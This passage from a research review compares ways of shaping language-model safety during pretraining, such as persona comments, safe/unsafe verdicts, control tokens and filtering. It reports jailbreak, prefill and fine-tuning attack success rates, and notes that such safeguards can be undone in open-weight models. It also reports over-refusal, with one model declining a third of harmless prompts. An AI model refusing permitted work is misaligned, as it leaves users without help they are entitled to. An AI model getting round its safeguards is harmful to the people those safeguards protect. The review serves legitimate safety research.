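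The quality labels may have been too coarse, with only three levels. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), divided the same scores into steps of a tenth, and the finer labels saved about as much training as web addresses did. A pair of tokens for "good" and "bad" is even coarser than three levels, so a developer who adds such a pair for safety probably shouldn't expect the model to learn faster as well.

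### Comments and verdicts instead of tags

Two projects from 2026 add more than a bare tag to the text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) use short first-person comments as labels. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the future assistant, and had a language model comment on web pages in light of it. Each comment appears at a random point in the page, after a marker for the assistant, and refers only to the page text before it. Training on these comments is meant to teach the model a consistent character, which post-training then connects to the assistant that users talk to.

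The team counted a page as harmful if SafeLM's classifier gave it a score of 3 or more, and added comments to all the harmful pages and to an equal amount of harmless text. The comments average 53 tokens and make up only 0.55 percent of the training data. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion.

At the larger size, the model that saw comments from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. At the smaller size, the gap was about 2 points. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining didn't help with the dilemmas, but it did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Models this small often hedge when they answer freely, so the researchers inferred the model's choices from the probabilities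 it gave to the options. This makes the results weaker evidence about what the model would do.

The method in *Beyond Safe Data* is closer to an ordinary safety label. A small classifier judges each passage of up to about 100 words, and its verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", follows the passage, along with the kind of harm if there is one. The training text ends after an "Unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The verdicts made attacks less successful at every model size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Adding verdicts in pretraining worked better than adding them only in post-training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model recognised 91 percent of unsafe answers when trained with verdicts in both stages, and 80 percent with verdicts only in post-training. Precision was slightly lower with verdicts in both stages, at 95 percent against 98.

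### Conditioning against filtering

SafeLM's developers found that a model trained only on text with a score of 0 was easier to attack than one trained on everything, and concluded that a model needs some exposure to harm to learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe base model under ordinary decoding. That model answered only 6.0 percent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 percent for the model that had the modified data from the start. But the two studies share authors and data, and the filter was very strict. The same classifier gave 77 percent of the documents in Minder's corpus a score of 0, so such a filter would remove the other 23 percent.

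Minder and colleagues tested a milder filter. All their models processed the same batches of text, which makes the comparison fair in terms of training compute, but for the filtered model, training ignored errors on pages with a score of 3 or more, about 5.5 percent of the tokens. Models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the filtered model, and those trained with comments from the start also did better on the dilemmas.

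The study is a less fair test of filtering, because the labels were poor. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore a sample of the flagged pages. Of 975 pages with the top score of 5, it gave only 2.7 percent a 5 again and judged 61 percent benign. Many of the benign pages were domain registration records, spam, safety data sheets or source code. It also lowered the score of 85 percent of the pages that had scored 3, which would put them below the team's threshold. The filter had therefore mostly removed harmless text, and a more accurate one might have done better. The audit didn't look for harmful pages the filter had missed. Adding comments is a safer way to use such labels than filtering, because a comment on a harmless page does little damage.

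The experiment in *Beyond Safe Data* avoids bad labels by using an invented world in which drugs cause known effects. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" count as harmless because a patient may need to know them, while telling someone which drug will cause heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers trained small models on different versions of this world, then attacked them by either writing the beginning of their answers for them or training them further on harmless examples.

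| Treatment of the harmful statements | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with safety verdicts added to the rest | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model could still give harmful answers because it had learned what each drug does and could reverse the relation. Removing every mention of a harmful effect stopped nearly all attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. The model with verdicts reached 75.0 percent. It had also gone through the same filter, so the result supports adding verdicts to filtering, not replacing it.

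With equal training compute, comments and verdicts have produced safer behaviour than filtering alone. None of these larger trials shows that a bare tag does too, because none compares a tag with a filter based on the same accurate labels, with everything else equal. For dangerous technical knowledge, filtering is still the better choice, though Rathi and Radford advise against relying on it as the only safeguard.

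### After post-training

Safety training at first hides the differences between these models. In *Safety Pretraining*, attack success after safety training was 1.6 percent for the ordinary model and zero for SafeLM with SafeBeam. The gap widened only after the further training on mathematics. When the team added the tag only during instruction training, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30 percent, compared with 8 percent when the tag was used in pretraining. However, the model tagged only during instruction training had ordinary pretraining data, while the other apparently had the rewritten pages and refusals too, so the tag's timing may explain only part of the difference.

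SafeLM's low figure may also be partly due to excessive caution. Its developers found no rise in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But in Minder's tests, SafeLM refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts, about twice as many as the models trained with comments. When Minder's team applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3 percent and attacks succeeded more often.

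The labels need support from later training. SafeLM's instruction data included some tagged examples, and *Beyond Safe Data* put verdicts into its post-training answers. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers from public datasets instead of answers written in the assistant's new character, most of the gain on moral dilemmas disappeared. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples also made every model more likely to comply with direct harmful requests, which went from succeeding about 2 percent of the time to 20 to 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought the figure back to about 2 percent. The models with comments from the start kept their lead on the dilemmas even without those safety examples.

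Once a company has released its model's weights, it can't mix safety examples into the training that others do. *Beyond Safe Data* tested how much this matters by removing the safety examples and the prompt format that starts a verdict. Without them, attack success rose from 0 to 20.75 percent after training on harmless examples, and from 7 to 79.5 percent after training on harmful ones. Conditioning therefore gives an open-weight model little protection against people who want to undo it, whereas filtering had a lasting effect in *Deep Ignorance*.

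### When the prompt pulls the other way

Korbak's control tokens sometimes failed when the prompt strongly suggested a different kind of text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with a simple formula. If *f* is the kind of text, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, an ordinary model in effect predicts the next word *x* from the preceding text *h* by

*p*(*x* | *h*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *p*(*x* | *h*, *f*) × *p*(*f* | *h*).

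Whoever writes the prompt controls *h*, and so influences the model's estimate of *f*. For example, a few Reddit-style sentences in the prompt make Reddit-like text more likely. If the developer supplies *f* directly, the model doesn't have to infer it from *h*.

The team built a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its labels through a separate channel, which the part that writes text can read but not change. The labels are 844 groups of features from a sparse autoencoder and cover many subjects and styles, not just harm. In tests, they steered the model towards a concept and had another model write prompts to suppress that concept. The steered model kept 92 percent of the concept's strength in its answers. Qwen2.5-3B, steered by an instruction in the prompt, kept 26 percent. A similar older model, trained to follow such instructions, kept 85 percent, so training explains much of the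 gap between the team's model and Qwen.

An attacker with access to the model's internals could still remove most of the steering. The new model also scored slightly lower than the older one on general tests, with 35.0 percent against 38.6 percent on the MMLU exam. The researchers attribute this to repeating their data nearly ten times. They tested control over ordinary concepts, and nobody has yet shown that such a channel keeps a model from writing harmful text.

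### The price of labelling

Bare scores take little computing. Minder's team needed about 579 GPU-hours to score a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens, more than twice as much as they trained on. Writing comments for 51.4 million documents took about 13,000. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter and token, which gives

6 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (500 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>21</sup>

operations for the 3-billion-parameter model. If a GPU manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, that is about 6,250 GPU-hours, so the comments probably took more computing than the training itself. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, they would take about a fifth as much as the training. Castillo and colleagues estimate that producing their detailed labels for a dataset used only once would take about half as much computing as pretraining.

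Developers may hesitate to add comments or hundreds of labels because of the extra computing, but that doesn't explain why they would avoid a simple toxicity tag. The idea has also attracted interest. LAION's *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* proposes the method and describes a model that reads about 2,000 words of a document and writes labels for it. Developers may doubt that results from small models will carry over to theirs, or prefer methods they can apply later. For example, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* presents steering after pretraining as simpler than annotating toxic sentences and better at balancing low toxicity with fluent text.

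Conditioning also requires a developer to choose the labels before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. Castillo and colleagues point out that a developer who later wants to control something the labels don't cover has to start pretraining again. Post-training takes much less computing to repeat, so a company whose rules change between releases has a practical reason to train them in at that stage.
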